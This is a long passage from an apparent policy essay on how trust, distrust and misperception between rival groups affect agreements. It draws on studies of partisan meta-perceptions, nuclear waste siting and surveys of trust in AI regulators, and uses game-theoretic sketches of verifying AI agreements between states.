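Penalties seem to work better where people already trust each other. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) compared 83 studies of public goods games and found that letting players punish each other increased cooperation more in high-trust societies. This may be because people in those societies expect others to punish cheats and not honest contributors. High-trust societies differ from low-trust ones in many other ways, so the finding is weak evidence that trust itself makes punishment work. But it suggests that a penalty copied from one country may be less effective in another.

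### From small games to decisions about technology

The ten units in the 42-nation experiment were together worth about 25 minutes of average pay, and most participants played for imaginary money. Using imaginary money seems to have made little difference. Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid players in cooperation or favouritism. But this only compares no money with a small amount, and the churches have far more to lose from being cheated, which raises their trust threshold.

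Uncertain outcomes could make groups more cooperative than most experiments suggest. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther replicated the usual finding that groups compete more than individuals when outcomes are certain. When chance affected the outcomes, however, groups cooperated more than individuals did, perhaps because members did not want to be blamed for a bad result. Negotiators who cannot predict what a model will do might be cautious for the same reason. They might also use the uncertainty to deny responsibility, which is harder in a game with written payoffs.

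The importance of specific expectations probably carries over outside the laboratory, because researchers find it in several kinds of game and can produce the effect by changing what people expect. Groups' competitiveness should carry over too, and may even be stronger outside the laboratory, where negotiators answer to members with long memories. The exact effect sizes probably do not carry over, because the churches and the federation have dealt with each other for years and will do so again, while most players met only a stranger on a screen.

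The experimenters also told the players what counted as cooperation, but the churches and the federation would have to agree on what the model should tell a teenager who asks about contraception before either side could break the agreement.

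## Do groups misjudge each other's values and motives?

If the churches distrust the civil-liberties federation because they are mistaken about it, accurate information should reduce their distrust, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors hoped it would between China and the West. If the churches are right about the federation, they will remain as distrustful as before, even with accurate information.

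The churches could be mistaken about the federation's values, its motives or its likely conduct. They might think its members want to end religious schooling when hardly any do, which is an error about values. They might make an error about motives by knowing what the federation wants from the AI model but blaming contempt for believers, when the reason is worry about teenagers getting bad medical advice. Or they might expect the federation to break an agreement it would keep. These errors need not go together, since an organization that wishes the churches well may still break a contract to please its donors. The trust threshold depends on conduct alone, so errors about values and motives raise distrust only if they change what the churches expect the federation to do.

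### Why the other side fights

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people in two conflicts what motivates each side. In the first of their five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated either their own party or the other one on a scale from 1 to 7. Those rating their own party said it was motivated more by love for its members (4.47) than by hatred of its opponents (3.63). Those rating the other party gave almost the reverse, 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate.

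The researchers then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza why many people on each side supported rocket attacks or bombing. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Who rated whom | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis on Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Palestinians on Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians on Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
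| Israelis on Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Israelis and Palestinians each thought that hatred drove the other side more than love did. The Israelis rated Palestinian hatred almost the same as the Palestinians themselves did, so a mediator who told the Israelis that Palestinians did not hate them would have contradicted what the Palestinians said about themselves. But the Israelis rated Palestinian love more than a point lower than the Palestinians did. The Palestinians rated Israeli hatred more than a point higher than the Israelis did.

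These gaps don't show which side was wrong, because people may flatter themselves when they explain why their own side drops bombs. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a mistake.

In a further study of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hate than love in Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These links are weak, accounting for about 5 and 2 per cent of the variation. They also don't show whether a harsh view of Palestinian motives makes people reject a deal, or whether people who already oppose a deal take a harsher view.

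The fifth study came closer to an answer by trying to change the ratings. The researchers offered some of 331 American partisans money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, people rated the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, they gave ratings of 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, close to how partisans in the study rated their own party (4.09 and 4.66). People seem to have been able to judge the other party more generously but needed a reason to do so. However, they may have guessed that the researchers would check their answers against how the other party rated itself, and predicted flattering self-ratings.

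Participants who received the offer became somewhat more optimistic about resolving the conflict and less inclined to think that the other party could never change. But their willingness to negotiate did not rise significantly, even though their descriptions of the other party's motives had completely reversed.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that American partisans who felt more threatened rated the other party more harshly, while their ratings of their own party did not vary with threat. If threat causes the harsh ratings, a veto over changes to the text might lead the churches to judge the federation's motives more kindly. The accusation of hatred may also be less common than it seems. According to *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Democrats and Republicans each consider the other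 side more unintelligent than immoral. People who think their opponents are unintelligent have less reason to suspect a trap, but they may still not trust them to be in charge.

### The same plan from a different author

Distrust can change how people read a text. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli-written peace plan. Participants rated it lower when it was attributed to the Palestinians than to the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

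Sometimes the dividing line was political rather than ethnic. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to the dovish Israeli government of the time, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" both saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks discounted their own government's proposal, apparently because they distrusted the politicians behind it.

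Judging the same vague text differently depending on who wrote it can be reasonable, even though it looks like prejudice. Suppose a clause is worth 4 to the churches if its author means it honestly, and −6 if it hides a loophole. If their own lawyers wrote it, the churches might put the chance of a loophole at 10 per cent, which makes the clause worth 3 on average. If the federation wrote it and they put the chance at 60 per cent, the same clause is worth −2. They would be right to accept it from their lawyers and refuse it from the federation, if the 60 per cent is accurate. A Chinese official reading an American proposal to slow down AI development must make the same kind of estimate.

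The experiments therefore show that distrust can lead people to reject a proposal they would otherwise have liked, but not that the distrust was mistaken. They do suggest an easy precaution, in which a mediator collects clauses from both sides and has each side rate them before learning who wrote them. This would not remove a real loophole, but it would stop the churches from seeing one in a clause they had written themselves.

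### What each side thinks the other thinks

Misjudgments are easier to establish when researchers can ask both sides the same question. Lees and Cikara (2019) did this in seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants in total, reported in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*. In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose his taxes. Some read about their own party doing this and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read about the other party doing it to theirs and said how much they disliked it themselves.

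Participants in both parties expected much more dislike than their opponents reported. They did so even when the researchers replaced the party names with "Party A" and "Party B", so the error can't come entirely from what people think of Democrats or Republicans. It appeared again in a sample of 536 people who matched the American population on age, gender, income and other characteristics. But Lees and Cikara found no sign of error when 499 people read about a party doing something that helped its rival. People apparently misjudge their opponents most when they are competing with them, as the churches and the federation would be.

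In a similar experiment on rules affecting men and women, women overestimated how much men would dislike changes that disadvantaged men. Men expected women to object strongly to changes that disadvantaged women, and their estimates were not significantly wrong, because women did dislike such changes more than men did. Lees and Cikara suggest that men reacted less strongly because they may have lost less from the changes, or that they may have understated their annoyance.

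In *The general fault in our fault lines*, Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2021 with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using whatever political division mattered locally. They found the same overestimate in most places. Participants considered topics such as a change to voting districts in Canada and a change to how water tariffs are calculated in Sudan. The choice of topics limits the result. In Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Political Polarization*, Kai Ruggeri says that opinions on less reported issues are often closer than people think, but that real differences exist on widely covered ones such as access to reproductive healthcare. The result may therefore not apply to a model's answers about contraception, a topic much closer to reproductive healthcare than to water tariffs.

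People can also overestimate hostility that is real and strong. *Why partisans feel hated* reports that Democrats rated Republicans at about 19 on a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, and Republicans rated Democrats at about 18. Most respondents believed that the other side liked them even less. But even a guess of zero was less than 20 points too low, and respondents given the correct figures would still have learned that their opponents disliked them intensely.

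Democrats and Republicans also underestimate each other's support for democratic principles, according to *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*. This may be because people infer what a party's voters believe from what its most visible members do. Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol had reason to suspect that part of the party rejected democratic rules, but not that all its voters did.

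Correcting a mistake about a group's values may not be enough to predict its conduct. Most Republican or Democratic voters may value fair elections more than their opponents suppose, but politicians make the decisions, and voters may re-elect a politician who breaks the rules. Similarly, a poll showing that most federation members respect religious upbringing would correct an error about their values, but the churches would still need to know how the federation's lawyers will use a vague phrase.

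Researchers have tested predictions of conduct much less often, partly because they would have to wait to see what the other side did. Yoder and Haynes could check predictions in their laboratory game, and many of their players were too pessimistic about their partners. Outside the laboratory, Waytz and colleagues asked Israelis how Palestinians would respond if Israel froze settlement building, but nobody could check the answers because Israel was not going to do it. There is good evidence, at least for political parties, that groups exaggerate each other's hostility and misjudge each other's values. The evidence on motives shows two incompatible accounts but not which is true, and there is little evidence on whether groups that expect betrayal are usually wrong.

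### Telling people the truth

Lees and Cikara also tested a correction by asking 1,122 partisans to estimate the other party's reaction, then showing some of them the real average from the earlier sample. Those who saw it agreed less that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger for people whose estimates had been less accurate, as expected if the correction works by removing an error. The researchers followed up with everyone a week later, and 73 per cent replied. They found no lasting effect, but thought the follow-up was probably too small to detect one.

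Four points would seldom change a negotiation. If a correction raised the churches' estimate of the federation's reliability from 50 to 54 per cent, the estimate would still be far below the two-thirds they need in the assurance game. Ruggeri and colleagues found that the correction also worked in other countries, so the effect seems real but modest.

Corrections may have more effect when the false belief is about something frightening. In four studies with a total of 4,741 people, reported in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that American partisans greatly exaggerated how much their rivals supported political violence. Telling them the truth reduced their own support for violence, as the assurance game would predict, and the reduction lasted about a month. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions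 in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar result in Israel, where Jewish and Arab citizens who learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence became more opposed to it themselves. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices*, found that corrections also had an effect among elected politicians.

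The largest comparison is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Jan Voelkel and colleagues published in 2024. They tested 25 short treatments, designed by academics and practitioners, on about 32,000 Americans. Nearly all the treatments reduced dislike of the other party, the best by roughly 10 points out of 100. The most effective introduced likeable people with different politics or stressed an identity that both parties shared. Only ten of the 25 reduced support for undemocratic practices or for violence, and five of those ten corrected false beliefs about the other party. Making people like their opponents more and making them more willing to follow the rules were therefore largely separate tasks, and the second matters more for the churches and the federation.

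Other results are less encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reports an experiment in which corrections had no effect on support for undemocratic practices or violence when people also received competing information. Outside an experiment, people nearly always receive competing information. If a mediator told the churches that few federation members oppose religious schools, someone would soon send them a speech by a member who does.

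Some political scientists doubt that the errors matter much. In repeated surveys of 9,810 American partisans in 2022 and 2023, a respondent's estimate of how many opponents supported violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next. Hostility towards the other party stayed fairly stable. Many respondents were probably guessing, and if their hostility had depended on those guesses, it should have changed with them. In three further experiments with 2,846 Americans, corrections changed what people believed about the other party but had no consistent effect on their hostility or their support for violence.

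These findings conflict with those of Mernyk and colleagues, perhaps partly because the studies used different wording or corrected different beliefs. In almost all of this research, people only answered questions, so they could say they were less willing to support violence without having to give anything up.

### Playing on the same team

Contact between groups might correct false beliefs more convincingly than a statistic, because people can see for themselves how the other group behaves. *Do They Dislike Us As Much As We Think* (2024) proposes contact as a remedy when people overestimate how much another group dislikes theirs.

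In an experiment published in 2020, Salma Mousa tested the effects of contact between Christians and Muslims in northern Iraq. She randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to amateur football teams that were either all Christian or included Muslim players. She then recorded the participants' behavior, which few of the correction studies did.

Christians who had played with Muslims were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Six months after the experiment ended, they were also more likely to be training with Muslims. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently.

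The players' behaviour changed even though their attitudes did not, and the change lasted much longer than any effect Lees and Cikara could detect from their correction. It was confined to football, perhaps because the players learned what to expect from Muslims in that setting and had no reason to expect the same from strangers in Mosul. If so, contact corrected their expectations about conduct without changing their view of the other group, and that may be enough for an agreement. Church and federation staff who spent a year jointly checking a model's answers might come to rely on each other for that job, though they would still have to convince their own members.

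### The "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest objections came from researchers who also wanted to limit the harm AI does. They thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already causing.

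Some policy researchers hope to unite the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps around shared practical aims. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of each. People in AI ethics supposedly consider the fear of runaway machines to be hype, while people in AI safety supposedly care mainly about human extinction and see it as a technical problem. Bristow and colleagues argue that this binary is false because the two communities overlap and disagree among themselves, and because it leaves out many other groups, such as open-source developers. They worry that sorting people into two camps makes stereotyping easier and hides those whose views cut across the divide.

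They also find a good deal of common ground. Both communities want strong regulation, support many of the same policies, and think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Both also fear that design flaws will be hard to reverse.

But Bristow and colleagues attribute only part of the dispute to misunderstanding. They say people in AI safety tend to care about protecting the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two groups also disagree about facts. Most people in AI safety think companies will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, whereas those in AI ethics consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future.

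The disagreement about facts can turn into distrust of motives. People who think runaway AI is practically impossible may look for another reason why a researcher talks about it constantly, and Bristow and colleagues list several. Talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors and staff, and draws regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Critics in AI ethics have therefore accused AI safety of elitism and conflicts of interest. Some in AI safety have replied that these critics are fighting over status. A sincere researcher could benefit a company without meaning to, so the benefit is poor evidence of bad faith, but it gives outsiders a reason to check who pays for the research.

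The evidence for the paper's claims is mixed. Bristow and colleagues draw heavily on press reports, personal blogs and social media posts, which are good evidence of what people accuse each other of but poor evidence of how many believe the accusations, because angry posts spread further than mild ones. They also withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every example. They believe that those who reject bridge-building are a minority, but they do not base this on a count. They make a reasonable case that the stereotypes misdescribe both communities' values, but they did not measure how accurately each community judges the other's motives, or what each would do if the other asked for support on a bill.

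Bristow and colleagues wrote in September 2024, so their paper can't show whether the split had narrowed or hardened by late 2026. Researchers could find out with a version of Lees and Cikara's experiment. They could show each community a proposal that would move money or attention towards the other's concerns, ask its members how much they object, and compare their answers with what the other community predicted. If the predictions were accurate, the two communities would have a real dispute over priorities, which explaining themselves to each other would not settle.

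## Whom different groups trust to govern a technology

People in AI ethics and AI safety both want strong regulation, but regulation needs a body to write the rules, interpret them and hear complaints. The churches and the civil-liberties federation would need such a body too, and it could settle their dispute only if both sides trusted it enough to accept decisions they disliked. Governments found it hard to create a body that people trusted that much in earlier disputes over nuclear power, biotechnology and nuclear waste.

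### Losing trust and gaining it

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that people lose trust in those who manage a hazard much more easily than they gain it. An accident or a lie is a visible event that newspapers report, while safe operation is a long series of uneventful days. People also tend to find bad news more credible than good news. Slovic saw public fights over hazards as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than as a result of ignorance or irrationality.

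Slovic asked 103 college students to rate how 45 invented news events about a local nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good event that raised trust substantially was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to shut the plant down.

This asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose a trustworthy regulator keeps 99 per cent of its promises and an untrustworthy one keeps 80 per cent, since even a careless regulator does most of its routine work. The churches start out 70 per cent sure that theirs is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, a kept promise raises that figure to 74 per cent, while a broken one lowers it to 10 per cent. After a broken promise, the regulator would have to keep its next 14 promises to bring the figure back above two-thirds.

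Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But people's existing views also affect how they take the news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both people's initial trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad mattered. The same event could therefore drive two groups further apart. If an AI company discloses a fault in its model, the federation might admire its honesty while the churches take the fault as proof of carelessness.

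People in these studies predicted how news would change their trust, and their predictions may not be accurate. The surveys also don't show how long the damage to trust lasts.

### Choosing whom to believe

A person deciding whether to support genetically modified crops may hear conflicting claims from a seed company and an environmental group. Her conclusion may depend less on how much she trusts either of them than on which she trusts more. *The “trust gap” hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) tested this idea with the 1999 Eurobarometer, a large European opinion survey, and a parallel telephone survey in the United States in 2000. It compared how far people wanted to encourage various medical and agricultural uses of biotechnology.

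A trust gap is a person's trust in one actor minus her trust in another. On a ten-point scale, someone who gives the seed company 8 and the environmental group 5 has a gap of 3. So does someone who gives them 5 and 2, although she trusts both much less. If the hypothesis is right, the two people should support the crops about equally.

Support was only weakly related to knowledge and education, which casts doubt on the common belief that teaching people more science will win them over. It was also weakly related to trust in particular institutions, but trust gaps predicted national levels of support for several of the applications. Priest and colleagues conclude that Europeans and Americans reacted differently to biotechnology because they trusted different actors, rather than because one public knew more.

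This result is partly unsurprising, because a gap uses two answers about trust, while trust in a single actor uses only one. A fairer test would compare the gap with both answers entered separately. The predictions also concerned whole countries, which differ in farming and newspapers as well as in whom their people trust. James (2006) describes the wider evidence that trust increases support for biotechnology as mixed, citing two sets of experiments in which trust had little or no effect.

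If the trust-gap idea is right, a campaign that raised public trust in AI companies and their critics by the same amount would barely change support for AI. The idea might also explain why a moderately trusted regulator can have trouble. Church members might have some confidence in the regulator but still believe their own leaders when the two disagree about what a model is teaching children.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada and Sweden

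In 1982 the US Congress instructed the Department of Energy to find a site for a deep repository for spent nuclear fuel. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state had no nuclear power plants, but the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there and had told people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. Surveys by Slovic and others found that Nevadans had little trust in the department.

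In 2002 Governor Kenny Guinn of Nevada used his right to object to the site, but Congress overrode him with the simple majority required in each chamber. Nevada kept fighting the repository in court and in Washington. The Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, and the funding stopped.

In Sweden, SKB, a company owned by the nuclear operators, was responsible for finding a repository site. The government could override a municipality's refusal only in exceptional circumstances. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected a repository in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar municipality. The municipal council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

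The people of Östhammar had some reason to believe they could say no, because SKB had already accepted two refusals. In Kydd's terms this was a costly signal, since a company that meant to force a repository on someone would have been less willing to leave. A fund financed by the industry also paid for municipalities to hire their own experts, so Östhammar did not have to take SKB's word for everything. Before choosing between Östhammar and its rival Oskarshamn, SKB agreed with both municipalities on local investment worth up to two billion kronor, with the larger share going to the one it did not choose.

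But the two cases differ in much more than the right to refuse. Swedes are among the most trusting people in the world. Östhammar already had a nuclear plant that employed many of its residents, whereas Nevada had none. The two countries also asked different people for consent. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported the repository, so the United States might have obtained consent if it had needed only the county's agreement.

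Distrust of the Department of Energy cannot by itself explain the American failure, because the same department opened a deep repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in 1999. That repository takes waste from nuclear weapons work, not spent fuel, and it had strong support in the town, where potash mining jobs were disappearing. Trust does not guarantee consent either, since voters in Storuman and Malå said no even though Sweden is a high-trust country. The power to refuse seems to have mattered at least as much as the level of trust, although two countries are too few to separate the effects.

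EnTrust's *Deliverable 5.2* (2023) describes an experiment with 4,082 people in Czechia, Germany, Italy and Serbia. Participants trusted authorities more, and were more willing to accept their decisions, when the authorities consulted people, explained their reasons and acted predictably. Each of these helped even without the others, largely because people felt more respected. The experiment was not about technology, and participants were answering a survey rather than living with a real decision.

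Agreeing on a model's values is harder than finding a site for nuclear waste. When a town refused to host the waste, SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, could look for a willing one. But if one rule has to cover every model in a country, the churches can't opt out and leave it to apply only to others.

### Why distrustful people may want more rules

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, found that countries where people distrust each other have more rules, which suggests that distrust does not simply prevent governance. They compared up to 57 countries. They measured trust with the standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted, and regulation by the number of steps an entrepreneur had to complete in 1999 to open a business legally.

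Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps (on a logarithmic scale). The link remained when Aghion and colleagues controlled for income, education and population. They also found a weaker link between distrust and the strictness of employment law.

The researchers also found, among about 73,000 people, that those who distrusted others were more likely than trusting people in the same country to think that the government should take more responsibility. The difference was small, about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. In former communist countries, distrust of others raised the probability of preferring a planned economy by four percentage points, and even distrust of the government itself raised it by three.

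This can make sense even if officials are corrupt. Aghion and colleagues explain why with a model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that anyone can open a business, that profits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each business does 1.5 of harm to other people because its owner is willing to pollute or cheat. Without rules, everyone opens a business and society loses 1 per person (an average profit of 0.5 minus the harm of 1.5).

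Suppose that each business needs a permit and that every official sells permits for bribes. Officials make the most money by asking for 0.5, which only the more profitable half of the owners will pay. Those businesses earn 0.75 on average and each does 1.5 of harm, so society loses an average of 0.75 per business, or 0.375 per person. The bribes don't add to this loss because they only move money between people. In this example, corrupt regulation is bad, but less bad than no regulation.

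In the model, distrust and regulation also reinforce each other, because families that expect to live among cheats and under corrupt officials see little point in raising honest children. Another society with the same economy could end up with honest citizens and light regulation.

These findings weaken but don't refute the claim that distrust blocks governance. The link between distrust and regulation disappeared when the researchers looked only at poor countries. They regard their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof. People who distrusted companies wanted the government to take more responsibility, but distrust of civil servants had no clear effect on that preference.

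A country can have many rules without its groups having agreed on them, since a majority can impose a permit system on everyone else. The churches and the federation might both want strict rules for the AI developer, and each might want them more because it distrusts the other, but they would still have to decide what the model should say about contraception.

Americans seem to want AI regulated, though many distrust both the government and companies to handle it well. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

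### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The broadest recent evidence comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew report on 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, mostly by telephone or face to face. Another 3,605 adults answered in the United States in March. Respondents rated their trust in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" as a lot, some, not too much or none at all, or said they were not sure.

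The table gives the percentage who had a lot of trust or some trust.

| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | – | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Median of all 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

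More than half of adults trusted their own country in 16 of the 25 countries. Majorities trusted the EU in 13, the United States in seven and China in four. In the United States, France, Italy, Greece, Japan, Argentina and Brazil, none of the bodies on the list was trusted by at least half of adults.

The EU comes closest to being trusted across borders as a regulator, but only 26 per cent of Brazilians and 36 per cent of Turks trusted it. Even among its own members, trust ranged from 38 per cent in Greece to 71 per cent in Germany. Many people were unsure about the EU, including 37 per cent in Japan. A body with little reputation there has a better chance of earning trust than one people already distrust.

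The United States and China would most need to agree on limits to advanced AI, but 76 per cent of Americans surveyed had little or no trust in China to regulate AI. The survey did not cover China, so it cannot show whether the distrust is mutual. Other countries were split, with Mexicans trusting China more (38 per cent against 24 per cent for the United States) and South Koreans trusting the United States far more (58 per cent against 21 per cent for China).

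Respondents were asked whether a government would regulate "effectively", which is mostly about competence, so their answers are of limited use for decisions about values. A Japanese respondent could believe the Chinese government can control its AI companies and still fear the values it would enforce.

In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Respondents probably weren't thinking about AI policy in much detail. People might therefore judge a new AI agency by their opinion of the government that set it up, before the agency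 had done anything.

Trust also varies with politics within countries. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15 per cent of those on the left. People on the right trusted the EU less. In the Netherlands, 61 per cent of them trusted it, compared with 85 per cent of people on the left. In Germany, trust in the EU was 78 per cent among most people but 43 per cent among supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany.

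The gap between the American parties may depend on which one holds the presidency. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president when Pew asked the question. Poushter and colleagues report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Some apparent trust in a state is therefore trust in whoever runs it, so Democrats might trust an agency more, and Republicans less, under a Democratic president.

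Trust also varied by education in the United Kingdom, where 67 per cent of people with postsecondary education trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent of those with less. Trust in one's own government was higher in India, Indonesia and Kenya than in France or Japan, so it did not simply rise with national income.

According to the news site dev.ua, Stanford University's more recent AI Index Report 2026 says that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the average was 54 per cent. In Pew's survey, Greece was below 31 per cent and the United States was above it, so the two American figures evidently come from different polls and do not show a fall from 44 to 31 per cent in a year.

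In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organizations, inside and outside government, to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Facebook ranked lowest. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used a general-purpose AI model, so it is weak evidence of whom Americans would choose now.

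There is much less evidence about the regulators who would do the daily work. In *Trust & Tech Governance*, a report for TIGTech, Sutcliffe notes that surveys often group them with government as a whole. She says that people appear to trust traditional regulators, and that distrust of technology governance comes mainly from the belief that it puts economic growth and profit ahead of society's values. If she is right, a regulator that visibly enforced rules against a powerful AI company might gain trust that a ministry responsible for promoting the industry could not.

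The research also covers countries unevenly. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 28 per cent concern the United States, far more than any other country. They also find that opinions of AI depend heavily on where people encounter it. Someone may trust an AI system that reads scans because she trusts her hospital, but distrust one that the police use because she distrusts the police. A single national regulator for all of AI would have to deal with people who trust it in some settings and distrust it in others.

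### Low trust or uneven trust

A government can often make rules even when trust is low on all sides. In such a society, the churches and the federation would both doubt the regulator, so they would share an interest in limiting its power. They could insist on published tests, short mandates and a right to appeal, much as distrustful voters support permits for businesses that might cheat them. Neither side would have to persuade the other that these safeguards are needed, but the safeguards take time and money, and they may fail where the courts are also corrupt.

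When groups differ in how much they trust a governing body, the group that trusts it sees little need for safeguards and may suspect the other side of trying to obstruct it, while the distrustful group sees the body as its opponent's ally. National averages can hide this division. In Germany, 71 per cent of adults trust the EU to regulate AI, but Pew's figures imply that supporters of Alternative for Germany made up about a fifth of those it interviewed, and most of these supporters did not trust the EU. Most Germans could have confidence in a decision on what AI models may say about immigration while these supporters saw it as imposed by their opponents.

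Uneven trust therefore seems a larger difficulty than low overall trust for collective value decisions, which usually need the consent of several groups. The evidence is indirect, because Pew did not ask anyone to accept or reject an actual rule, and nobody has compared a large number of technology disputes by both the level and the distribution of trust. Low trust could still be worse for tasks that depend on voluntary help, such as reporting faults in a model.

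Uneven trust may also be easier to work around. Suppose 80 per cent of church members trust one auditor and 20 per cent trust another, and the reverse is true of the federation's members. Neither auditor alone could certify a model for both sides, but each side would have some reason to accept a model that both auditors had approved. If only half of each group trusted either auditor, adding a second auditor would reassure people much less. But auditors who answer to rival groups can block each other for years, and the developer would need to know what its model should do in the meantime.

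## Can verification replace trust between rival states?

Two groups in one country can each choose an auditor and rely on a court to punish whoever breaks the agreement. Rival states have no court above them with that power, but they can still use inspections, measurements or records to verify that each is keeping the agreement. Verification between states works mainly as a warning, because a state that learns early that its rival is cheating can stop complying before it falls far behind.

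Suppose two states agree to limit how powerful an AI model their companies may train. Their payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 0) are the same as those of the churches and the civil-liberties federation, so their trust threshold is also 2/3. Inspectors who raise the alarm in time might increase the payoff of being betrayed from 0 to 1.5. If *p* is again the probability that the other side keeps the agreement, keeping it is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*. Breaking it is still worth *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, which is the new trust threshold.

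A government that put its rival's reliability at 0.4 would have broken the agreement without inspection. With inspection, keeping it is worth 2.5 and breaking it 2.4, so the government does better to keep the agreement even though it expects its rival to cheat. Early discovery would probably also reduce the gain from cheating. If it cut that gain from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would fall further, to 1/4.

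Inspection helps more when it gives more warning. A state needs years to build a missile force, so inspectors can detect cheating while rivals still have time to respond. If an AI developer that cheated could pull decisively ahead in two months, an alarm after seven weeks would leave the other side less than two weeks to respond, and its payoff from being betrayed would still be close to 0.

### What inspectors learn

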